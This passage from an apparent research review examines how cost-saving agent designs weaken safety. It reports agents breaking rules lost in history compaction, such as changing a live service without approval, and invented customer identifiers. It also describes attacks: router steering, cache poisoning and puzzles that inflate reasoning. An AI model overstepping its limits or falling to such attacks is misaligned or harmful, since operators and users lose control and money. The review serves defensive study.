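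That average covers eight methods, including two that do not write summaries and kept almost none of the rules. Summaries written by language models kept about 23%, but this varied widely. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in the research histories and 7% in the chats. Each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a rule from the first one may have looked out of date by the end. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in software issues.

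Safety rules survived more often when the history was short, when the rules appeared near its end, or when the user repeated them or called them important. None of these factors made retention reliable at 100,000 tokens.

The researchers also tested six of the rules on an agent that could act freely with tools. The next table shows how often it complied, leaving out unclear cases.

| What the agent received | Compliance |
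|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule included | 73.4% |
| Summary only | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

When the agent had only a summary of its history, it followed the safety rule little more often than if it had never received the rule. Even with the full history, which still contained the rule, the agent broke it in about a quarter of cases. It followed the rule much more often when given a short summary followed by the rule than when given a long history with the rule at the beginning. Part of this advantage probably comes from placing the rule right before the request.

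Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the length of 20 real agent instruction files five times in a row, with instructions to keep every safety rule word for word. The share of rules remaining fell to 53% after one round and 10% after five. Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, a harsher reduction than most agents apply to their instructions. The researchers also cut off any output over the target length, which could have removed some rules the model had kept.

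### Compaction or the missing rule?

An agent with a shortened history might break safety rules because the rules were removed, or because having less history makes it careless even when the rules remain. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities using simulated office and software tasks. They tested five models, mostly budget ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

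In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a failed service. It was not allowed to change the live service, and if a trial run failed, it had to wait for the person in charge. The trial run always failed, and the agent then gained access to a tool that could make the change immediately. Tencent's model HY4 asked for approval when the summary of its history contained the rules, but it changed the live service when the summary mentioned only the goal, the failed trial and the available version.

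Across four such tasks, with 100 runs per condition, the results were as follows:

| What the agent received | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

The goal, tools, time pressure and models were the same in all three conditions. This is strong evidence that the missing rules caused the violations and that shortening the history did no harm by itself.

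The 87% does not estimate the risk in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the rules out of the summary, so the experiment cannot show how often a real summariser would drop them. They also chose four tasks that had already produced many violations. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate was 62%, and in the safest task it was 20%. The summaries that kept the rules put them under a separate heading, which made them easier to notice than a passing mention.

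Calling this behaviour a loss of control is also debatable. An agent left with only an instruction to restore a service, and a tool for doing so, is arguably following the instructions it still has. Some models were still much more careful than others. Across the ten tasks, HY4 broke the missing rules in 30% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 92%. Given the same incomplete summary about abusive accounts, HY4 asked whether to suspend them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five.

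In six other tasks, agents that could see all the rules still broke them in 9.3% of runs when a forbidden action was available, compared with 55% when the rules were missing.

### The rule absent, present, compacted and pinned

In the next experiment, real summarisers wrote the summaries. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. For example, a company might forbid sending email to outsiders, and a user might later ask the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. In the last condition, the harness pinned the rule by keeping its exact wording outside the summary and adding it back after compaction. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke the rule, with 27 runs of each model per condition.

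| Model | No rule | Rule in full history | After compaction | Compacted, rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

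The first column shows what the models do when nobody has forbidden the action. Compaction brought them most of the way back to that behaviour. DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rule, but with so few runs that could be chance.

After compaction, violations rose most for rules that a company had invented, such as those about spending limits, languages or email recipients. These violations rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6 points, because the models often refuse requests to break these norms even without a rule. A test that covers only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the increase.

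GLM-5.1's perfect score came from its summaries rather than its behaviour as an agent. When Chen gave GLM summaries written by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. DeepSeek broke the rule in 13% of runs when given GLM's summaries. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the differences are large. A developer could therefore run a cheap agent and pay a more careful model to write the occasional summary.

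As Chen cut the summary of the agent's history from 300 words to 15, the share of safety rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. An attacker can also lead the summariser to leave out a rule by planting text in material the agent reads.

The effect also appeared with the summarising component of LangMem, an agent memory library that developers already use. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. But a rule in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, was not affected when the harness excluded that message from compaction.

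### Stronger agents and real users

These studies mostly used small or mid-range models, short tasks, or rules with little connection to the work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on projects that take hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program but were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the existing program in new code.

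On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and the tenth dropped about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. But the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started. The researchers had also picked programs on which cheating was less common, which made any effect harder to detect.

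Task scores did not reflect the loss of safety rules. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to performance, but the agent went through many more compactions and had more chances to lose a rule. A developer who looked only at task scores would see the saving and miss the added risk.

In 44 real coding sessions between users and Claude Code, summaries kept 81% of the users' requirements, compared with 17% in the artificial tests. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the users' requirements described what to build, which a summary needs to be useful. Summaries lost only 6% of requests for features but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents then violated the missing instructions.

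The difference makes sense, since an agent can often work out what it is building from its files. But if a user says in conversation not to touch a certain folder, the summary may be the only place that instruction could survive.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep the rules. In the chat histories, adding this instruction in one sentence raised the share of rules that survived from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with a smaller Qwen model. Methods that store the rules separately did much better.

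| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100 | One sentence |
| Pin the rule outside the summary (Chen) | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | About 47 tokens |
| Collect rules from each user message with a small model (Wang and colleagues) | 90% to 95% of rules survived | Up to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history |
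| Sort content by how much change it tolerates (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 96% of rules survived five rounds, compared with 10% | One classification per item |

At the cached price used earlier, reading 47 extra tokens on each of a thousand calls would cost about 1.4 cents. Pinning also did not make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule and 90% with the same rule in the full history.

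Pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote, and it does not show the agent whether a later message has the authority to change them. When Chen added a false update claiming to come from the operator, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of runs. Adding a warning that messages could not override the rule lowered the rate to 10%. For actions such as deletion, a check outside the model can enforce the rule even if the summary omits it.

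A system must identify rules before it can protect them from summarization. *RECAP* (2026) leaves the original task instruction and the most recent steps unsummarized, which protects a rule stated at the beginning but not one the user adds halfway through. Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads every user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, so it catches later rules too. But it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opened with a tool, because it reads only user messages.

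Zerhoudi and colleagues sort the agent's instructions into five types. Safety rules must stay exactly as they are. Procedures can be reworded if they still produce the same result, and facts can lose some detail. Preferences can be merged, and records of past events can be deleted. If the rules and procedures do not fit in the available space, the system reports that it cannot shorten the history safely.

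The 96% in the table is partly a result of how the researchers measured it. The classifier decided which items counted as rules, and the system then preserved those items. In practice, the hard part is recognising the rules. When asked to name the type of each item, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of rules phrased as plain facts, such as a patient's allergy to penicillin. When asked instead whether an action could become unsafe without that information, it recognised 90%.

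In a test with 200 medical cases, sorting preserved 95.5% of the safety information, compared with 81% for an ordinary summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping only the beginning of the text preserved 93.5%, which was not significantly worse than sorting. That method may do well when the important warnings come first, but it would lose any rule that appears after the cutoff.

Compaction does not have to make an agent less safe. In the experiments that kept the rules in a prominent place, agents broke them rarely or never, and in Wang and colleagues' tool test they complied more often than with the full history. Most of the loss in safety comes from summarizing standing rules like any other old message. Some loss will remain as long as classifiers miss rules. Protecting the rules also limits how much can be cut when they make up most of an agent's instructions. In a retail customer service test,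 Zerhoudi and colleagues could only shorten a 1,338-token policy to 1,136 tokens because most of it was rules and procedures.

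## What new weaknesses do routing, caching and variable reasoning introduce?

Routing, caching and variable reasoning save money by handling some requests more cheaply than others. An attacker who can influence which requests are handled cheaply can make an answer less safe or more expensive. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks on commercial services, though almost always with their own test data and without real victims.

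### Routers and cascades

A router is a small classifier that estimates how difficult each request is and sends it to a cheap or a strong model. A cascade tries the cheap model first, scores its answer with a checker, and calls the strong model only if the score is too low. In an agent, this check has to come before the action, because calling the strong model afterwards cannot undo an action such as deleting an email. The checker also has to test for harm, since one that scored only quality would accept a competent answer to a dangerous request.

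If a router sends a share *s* of requests to the cheap model, the average unsafe rate is

*s* · *r*(cheap) + (1 − *s*) · *r*(strong)

where *r* is each model's unsafe rate on the requests it receives. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against the cheap model and 5% against the strong one, and the cheap model gets 20% of requests (the figures are invented). The average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

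That average assumes that the router treats attacks like ordinary requests. An attacker who can steer every attack to the cheap model succeeds 40% of the time. If one request in a thousand is an attack, this raises the cheap model's overall share only from 20% to 20.08%, which would be hard to notice in a cost report. Steering can multiply the attacker's success rate by at most 1/*s*, so it matters most to companies that seldom use their cheap model. If a company already sends that model 90% of requests, steering raises the success rate only from 36.5% to 40%.

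Averages can mislead even when nobody manipulates the router, because it may send most harmful prompts to the less safe model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model that is easy to jailbreak, and found that they sent most of the harmful test prompts to Mistral. Harmful questions are often short and simply worded, which may be why routers that sort prompts by difficulty send them to the weaker model.

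### Driving up the bill

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) searched for short strings of text that make any request look difficult to a router. They tested four open-source routers, each set to send about half of all requests to the strong model. When they had full knowledge of the router, adding one string to every request moved 73% to 100% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model to the strong one. Strings developed on a different router were less reliable, moving 16% of these requests for one pair of routers and all of them for another.

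The answers generally did not get worse. Scores on school mathematics problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model was better at them. A user could therefore use this attack to get better answers at the operator's expense.

The team also tried 40 of these strings on commercial routers in late 2024, without knowing how the routers worked.

| Service | Cheap model's requests moved to the strong one | Cost of 72 questions |
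|---|---|---|
| Unify | 79% to 91% | Rose from $0.13 to about $0.22 |
| OpenRouter | All with nine strings, none with the other 31 | Rose from $0.03 to $0.25 when the attack worked |
| NotDiamond | 15% to 21% | Not measured |

This weakness therefore existed in deployed products, although the services may have changed since.

Shafran and colleagues tested one defence, a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. On one router, it caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they made their strings look more natural, the filter caught none. They discussed other defences without testing them. A second model could inspect or rephrase each request, but that would use up much of the saving from routing. An operator could also watch for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often, but an attacker could evade this by opening new accounts.

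### Steering harmful requests to the weaker model

Steering requests to the weaker model threatens safety more directly. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral, an older open model, as the weak one. They asked each model 50 harmful questions, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The table shows the most successful attack on each router.

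| Router's method | Sent to weak model, before / after | Harmful answers, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (scores how well each model suits the request) | 50.0% / 96.2% | 42.8% / 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 50.4% / 72.6% | 45.2% / 58.9% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 50.0% / 61.4% | 45.2% / 52.4% |
| Language model that scores difficulty | 50.0% / 67.0% | 40.4% / 50.8% |

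The mixture formula gives 43.2% before the attack and 73.5% after it, which almost exactly matches the first row. The change in routing is therefore enough to explain the extra harmful answers.

Pushing requests towards the weak model was usually harder than pushing them towards the strong one, because added text tends to make a request look more complex. Two of the three attacks on the language-model router even sent slightly more requests to GPT-4o. The damage also depends on how much the two models' injection rates differ. The difference is much smaller between GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. If a router chose between them, the same shift as in the first row would raise the attack success rate within 15 attempts from about 32% to 43%.

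The evidence from a deployed product is second-hand. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a news report that attackers got harmful requests past GPT-5's router by adding a short phrase, which made the router send them to a cheaper, less secure model. They do not give a success rate.

Neither team put a router inside an agent. An agent's prompt includes emails and web pages, so an attacker who hides an instruction there might also be able to hide text that sends the next step to the weaker model. If so, the attacker would not need to be a user of the system.

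Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a detector to block these attacks by comparing each new request with several normal ones. It caught over 99% of the known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. The detector learned from examples of such attacks, so it may do worse against new ones, as the filter for unnatural text did.

### Sending sensitive requests to a stronger model

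A router can also make a system safer by sending risky requests to the stronger model. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The company said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

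This kind of routing lowers *s* for the requests where the gap between the models matters most. In the invented example, if a router recognised 90% of attacks and sent them to the strong model, but treated the rest like ordinary requests, the average attack success rate would fall from 12% to 5.7%. But attackers would then look for attacks that the router misses, and a test on familiar requests may not show how many there are. *False Floors* (2026) argues that evaluations of safety routing break down when the requests change.

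### Prompt caching and response times

Prompt caching makes re-read text cheaper in the inbox example. The provider stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. This makes the answer arrive sooner without changing its content. If customers share a cache, one customer can send a text and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text.

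In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They sent a long random prompt from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed how long the reply took to start. By comparing these times with those for entirely new prompts, they found caching at eight providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

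OpenAI was one of the seven, but its shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. The caches for its chat model and Anthropic's were shared only within each customer's organisation, as the documentation said.

Deployed products had this weakness, but it exposed little information. An attacker had to guess a long text and could learn only whether someone had already sent it. The researchers could not reconstruct unknown prompts word by word. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

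Giving each user a separate prompt cache removes the leak. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the saving, because different users seldom send long prompts that begin identically. Agents should keep especially much of it, because most of what an agent re-reads is its own history.

### Wrong matches in semantic caches

A semantic cache stores whole answers. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question's numbers are close enough to an earlier question's, the system returns the earlier answer without calling the model.

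Questions with similar meanings can need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel one. A chatbot that confused the two questions would give the wrong instructions, while an agent that reused stored actions might cancel a subscription the customer wanted to pause.

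In laboratory tests that replayed about 210,000 stored requests from two public benchmarks, a cache with a loose similarity threshold answered 11% to 34% of requests incorrectly. The true rates are probably lower, because a human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels.

A second model can check doubtful matches before the cache uses them. A perfect checker would have raised the share of requests the cache could answer by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checker raised it by only 0.9 to 3.1 points on one benchmark and made the cache worse on the other. When trained on each dataset, the checker outperformed a fixed threshold in all 18 settings tested. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the same kind of training made results worse because the traffic changed over time.

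An attacker can also cause wrong matches deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the numbers in a semantic cache to a hash, a short code used to identify data. A secure hash changes completely when the data changes slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same hash. A semantic cache cannot have this protection because it needs similar questions to match.

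They also derive a minimum error rate for cached replies. If a stored answer is right for a share *c* of incoming questions and the cache returns it for a larger share *h*, at least 1 − *c*/*h* of those replies are wrong. For example, if the answer is right for 10% of questions but the cache returns it for 15%, at least a third of the replies are wrong. Loosening the threshold to save more money raises *h* but leaves *c* unchanged, so the minimum error rate rises.

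In one attack on caching, an attacker words a malicious request so that its embedding, the list of numbers the cache uses to compare requests, resembles that of an ordinary question. The cache stores the reply and later gives it to another user who asks the ordinary question. The attack succeeded on about 87% of 50 test questions on GPTCache, an open-source cache, and on 81% and 88% on caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, respectively. The researchers supplied the victims' questions, so the results show a weakness in commercial products but no harm to real customers.

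The consequences were worse for agents that stored tool calls. Their rate of choosing the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent reused a planted reply and sold 5,000 shares.

Adding a secret string to every question before comparing it cut the share of captured questions by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops attackers from reaching other people, but loses the savings from reusing one answer for similar questions from different users. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between performance and security is hard to avoid.

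Newer defences suggest that this trade-off may be smaller than earlier work indicated. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) deletes parts of a stored question and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the new one, a sign that someone added text to force a match. Malicious requests reworded to evade this check rarely got the model to produce the harmful reply. *LaCache* (2026) reports completely stopping one kind of planted entry with almost no extra delay.

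### Content that makes an agent think longer

Attackers can lengthen a model's reasoning as well as shorten it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted long puzzles in web pages and other material that a model reads to answer a question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then usually answered the user's question as well as it did without the puzzle. The extra reasoning raised the bill for whoever paid for the tokens, while the user saw nothing wrong.

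The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 at three effort settings. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question.

| Reasoning effort | Without the puzzle | With the puzzle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 times |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 times |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 times |

Setting reasoning effort to low instead of high halved the cost of an attack, but an attacked model at low effort still used six times as many reasoning tokens as an unattacked one at high effort. Lowering the setting therefore does not cap a developer's bill. At the earlier price of $15 per million tokens, an email that triggered 10,000 extra tokens would add 15 cents, which is more than half of the 28 cents that the model's work on the whole inbox cost.

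The attack also worked on coding agents in their standard set-ups, although the researchers created the files used in the test. A puzzle placed in an agent's instruction file increased the amount of reasoning 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code's other output also grew more than fourfold, partly because the agent wrote extra files to solve the puzzle. All three agents' code still passed every test, so a developer who checked only the finished work would have missed the attack.

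Newer models were not more resistant to attack. When attacked, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, while the much older and cheaper Claude 3.7 used 1,710.

Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious prompts missed the attack, probably because a puzzle breaks no content rule. Rewriting retrieved text before the model read it kept reasoning between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal level, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. A strict token limit would cap the cost of each attack, but the model might run out of tokens before it answered the user, and the developer would still pay for the tokens spent on the puzzle.

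## How much do safety checks cost, and what is lost by leaving them out?

The remaining way to save money is to drop safety checks. Many of them cost little to run. A fixed rule takes less than a millisecond, and one recent set of classifiers adds about 1% to a model's computing costs. The larger costs come from legitimate work that a check blocks, the extra steps an agent takes after a block, and the time of people who approve actions. Dropping a check can therefore save a lot if it is slow or overcautious, but almost nothing if it is cheap and accurate.

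### What each kind of check adds

An input classifier, usually a small model, scans the emails and web pages that an agent reads for hidden instructions. An output classifier scans what the agent writes. A rule engine checks each proposed action against fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A second model can review the action in context, and a person can approve it. In the inbox example, a rule could stop the agent from forwarding invoices to strangers, but only a reviewer who understood the request could tell whether the recipient was the new accountant.

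Several studies timed these checks on ordinary tasks. *Sapien* (2026) tested a rule engine, with a model writing new rules before each task. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a small model trained to review every tool call. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared the classifier Llama Guard 3 with a reviewer that can also ask the user a question. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a fast permission check with a general model acting as judge.

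| Check | Added delay | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine (*Sapien*) | Under 1 ms per step | 43 to 100 s per task to write the rules, 4.4 to 8.5 s per blocked action |
| Classifier (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 0.15 s per step | Gives no reason for its verdict |
| Reviewer that can ask (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 s per step | 78 tokens per step |
| Trained reviewer (*StepGuard*) | 0.60 s per call | 195 tokens per call |
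| Fast permission check (*Jev-Guard*) | 1.33 s per task | 80% of normal tasks completed |
| General model as judge (*Jev-Guard*) | 4.80 s per task | 89% of normal tasks completed |

The studies used different hardware and agents, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. StepGuard's reviews took up 7% of total task time, which few users would notice. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* made each step take 42% longer, but it gives the person settling a doubtful case a reason and a question instead of only the label "unsafe".

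Failing to complete tasks because of a safety check can matter more than the delay the check adds. Both checks in *Jev-Guard* stopped every attack, but the agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster check and 57 with the slower one. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the faster check saves 3.5 seconds per task, but the agent completes about one fewer task in every eleven, which is a bad trade for most companies.

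Rule-based checks can stop many attacks, but they also block legitimate actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a rule-based gate and a sandbox that isolates the agent cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%. The gate used no tokens, whereas asking a commercial model cost an average of $0.22 per decision. But the gate wrongly refused 20.4% of legitimate actions, and case-by-case review only lowered that to 11.1%. Claude Opus 5, working from a prompt alone, wrongly stopped one of 30 harmless actions and let through 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The gate and Claude were tested on different cases, so their results are only roughly comparable.

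Combining rules with model checks can keep most of the speed. *ToolFence* (2026) applies rules to expected tool calls and uses a model only for the rest. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an older defence that repeatedly calls a model to write and run restricted code.

A few safeguards even save money. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), giving the agent only the tools that seemed relevant cut token use on a set of normal tasks from 0.84 million to 0.49 million, probably because the model had fewer tool descriptions to read. In the experiments on compacted histories, pinning a rule outside the history added almost no overhead.

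### When a second model blocks actions

Blocking an action does little good if the agent then fails the task or breaks a different rule. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a block on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The agents had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything and get explicit consent for irreversible steps, and they were not allowed to invent details such as customer numbers.

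The team compared three architectures. In Tool-Calling, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In Triad, the same model also planned each action before proposing it, then checked it against general principles. Triad-Safety differed only in adding the company's policy to the checking prompt. The agent could revise a rejected action up to three times, after which the last version took effect even if the check rejected it.

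Two small open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Chinese GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each architecture, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table shows the share of tasks they completed, followed by the share they completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
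| gpt-oss-20b, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Checking barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and almost none of gpt-oss's completions were safe with or without it. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier blocked 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions gpt-oss proposed in retail. They argue that this is because agents rarely find a permitted alternative after a block. Sometimes they did, as when an airline agent was about to refund a ticket that no longer qualified. After the verifier rejected the refund, the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person.

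The paper's own figures suggest instead that the agents were bad at these tasks whether or not the verifier rejected anything. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither problem.

The verifier also seems to have missed the most common violation, invented identifiers. These appeared in 93.7% of gpt-oss's retail runs, but the verifier intervened in only about half of the gpt-oss retail runs it checked. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier had instructions to approve all such lookups, so it would probably have approved this one. Sah and colleagues propose a simple rule that would stop this by requiring every identifier to come from the customer or an earlier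 tool result.

Sah and colleagues found that the two checked architectures used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Some of the extra tokens went to planning, but the share is unknown because the study had no architecture that planned without checking. Even so, a checked architecture sometimes used fewer tokens per safe completion. With GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, safe completions rose from one in 150 runs under Tool-Calling to eight in 150 under Triad. Tokens used per safe completion fell from about 8.7 million to 2.4 million, though both figures rest on very few safe completions.

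The experiments varied the number of turns allowed, not the length of the task, although the title also suggests that the loss depends on task length. gpt-oss completed 16.0% of the airline tasks within five turns under Tool-Calling and 9.3% under Triad-Safety. The gap fell to 2 points within ten turns and disappeared within twenty. For GLM-4-9B, a gap of about 3 points had opened by turn 30, which is within the margin of error. In a separate retail test of gpt-oss, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased completions from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 added nothing. These results do not show a loss in success that keeps growing with length.

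Triad's token use grew relative to Tool-Calling's in long runs. For GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks, Triad used 2.2 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling on average and 2.8 times as many at the 95th percentile (355,000 against 129,000).

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats the verifier tax as the most consequential single-study finding it covers, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low because no independent team has replicated it. The result also comes from two small models that failed at least 70% of tasks, so it may not hold for the stronger models companies use today.

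### Where extra checking stops paying

Another experiment, in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), measured the same safeguard at several strengths. It used teams of agents that pass messages to one another while solving mathematics, data analysis and general knowledge tasks. An attacker planted one false claim in the messages, sometimes disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. Other agents could then repeat the claim until it shaped the team's final answer.

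The safeguard splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back for correction. The three settings differ in how they treat claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. Speed labels them uncertain and passes them on, Balanced checks those from the most influential agents, and Strict checks them all.

Safe completion is the share of runs that produce a usable answer without the false claim. Tokens per safe completion is the average number of tokens used in those runs. Unlike the cost per safe completion defined at the start, it leaves out the tokens used in failed runs. This shows in the results for one attack, where a self-checking team succeeded only 5% of the time but averaged just 9,300 tokens per safe completion.

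The last column below shows the estimated extra tokens for each step up, assuming failed runs use as many tokens as safe ones. For example, 100 runs at Speed use about 848,000 more tokens than 100 self-checked runs and produce 56 more safe completions.

| Setting | Safe completion | Tokens per safe completion | Time | Extra tokens per extra safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check themselves | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 s | – |
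| Speed | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 s | 15,000 |
| Balanced | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 s | 321,000 |
| Strict | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 s | 1,338,000 |

Returns fall sharply after Speed. At $3 per million tokens, an extra safe completion costs about 5 cents in the first step, 96 cents in the second and $4 in the third. Strict checking could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost the company hundreds of dollars. But the gain in the third step could easily be due to chance, since it is 1.4 points before rounding in the detailed results, or about 15 more safe runs out of 1,080.

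On the same assumption, counting the failed runs changes which option is cheapest. Self-checking then uses about 39,800 tokens per safe completion and Speed about 24,100, because more than two-thirds of the self-checked runs produce nothing safe. Leaving out the safeguard would save money on each run but raise the cost of each safe completion.

However, an attacker interfered with every run in this experiment, whereas a company pays for checks on all its runs, including the great majority that nobody attacks. If attackers targeted one run in a thousand, and the safeguard used the same number of tokens on the others, an extra safe completion at Speed would take about 15 million tokens, or $45.

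The averages also combine systems with different results. Balanced helped most in LangGraph, where one agent directs the others. It raised safe completion there from 58% to 86% against claims disguised as company policy. In AutoGen, where all the agents read the same conversation, Strict used more than 2.5 times as many tokens as Speed and improved safe completion by at most about 3 percentage points.

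Xie and colleagues measured completion as well as infection, which showed that two rival safeguards stopped most attacks but rarely left a usable, uninfected answer. AGrail, which reviews whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79% of final answers, but only 11% of runs ended in a usable, uninfected answer. A guard that restricts which agent may act next kept the claim out of 76% of final answers, and 16% of its runs ended in a usable, uninfected answer.

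The safeguard did even worse when it could check for false claims but not block them. It used 34,991 tokens and kept the false claim out of 3.1% of answers, compared with 7,365 tokens and 2.2% with no safeguard. A developer who pays for warnings that the system doesn't act on may get almost no protection.

### A safeguard with an adjustable limit

Most checks judge each action separately, so an agent can take a series of slightly risky actions without triggering any check. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sets one risk budget for the whole task. Before each action, the system samples 200 possible outcomes, scores the harm in each, and averages the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the very worst. If that score fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the system subtracts its risk from the budget. Otherwise the agent tries something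 else, and after repeated failures the system stops the task with a safe reply.

The default budget is 20. In the rule-based part of the scoring, a harmless read counts about 0.4 against it, while sending data to an outside address at the highest risk level counts at least 39. The agent could read dozens of files but never send data out at that risk level. Lowering the budget blocked more harmful and harmless steps, and raising it blocked fewer of both.

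This method needs 2.34 times as much computation as an unguarded agent, mostly for the sampling. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 3.9% for the older GPT-4o and from 6.8% to 1.4% for the newer GPT-5.2. Task completion rose from 57% to 63% for GPT-4o and barely changed for GPT-5.2. As models get harder to attack, the same safeguard prevents fewer successful attacks for the same relative increase in computation.

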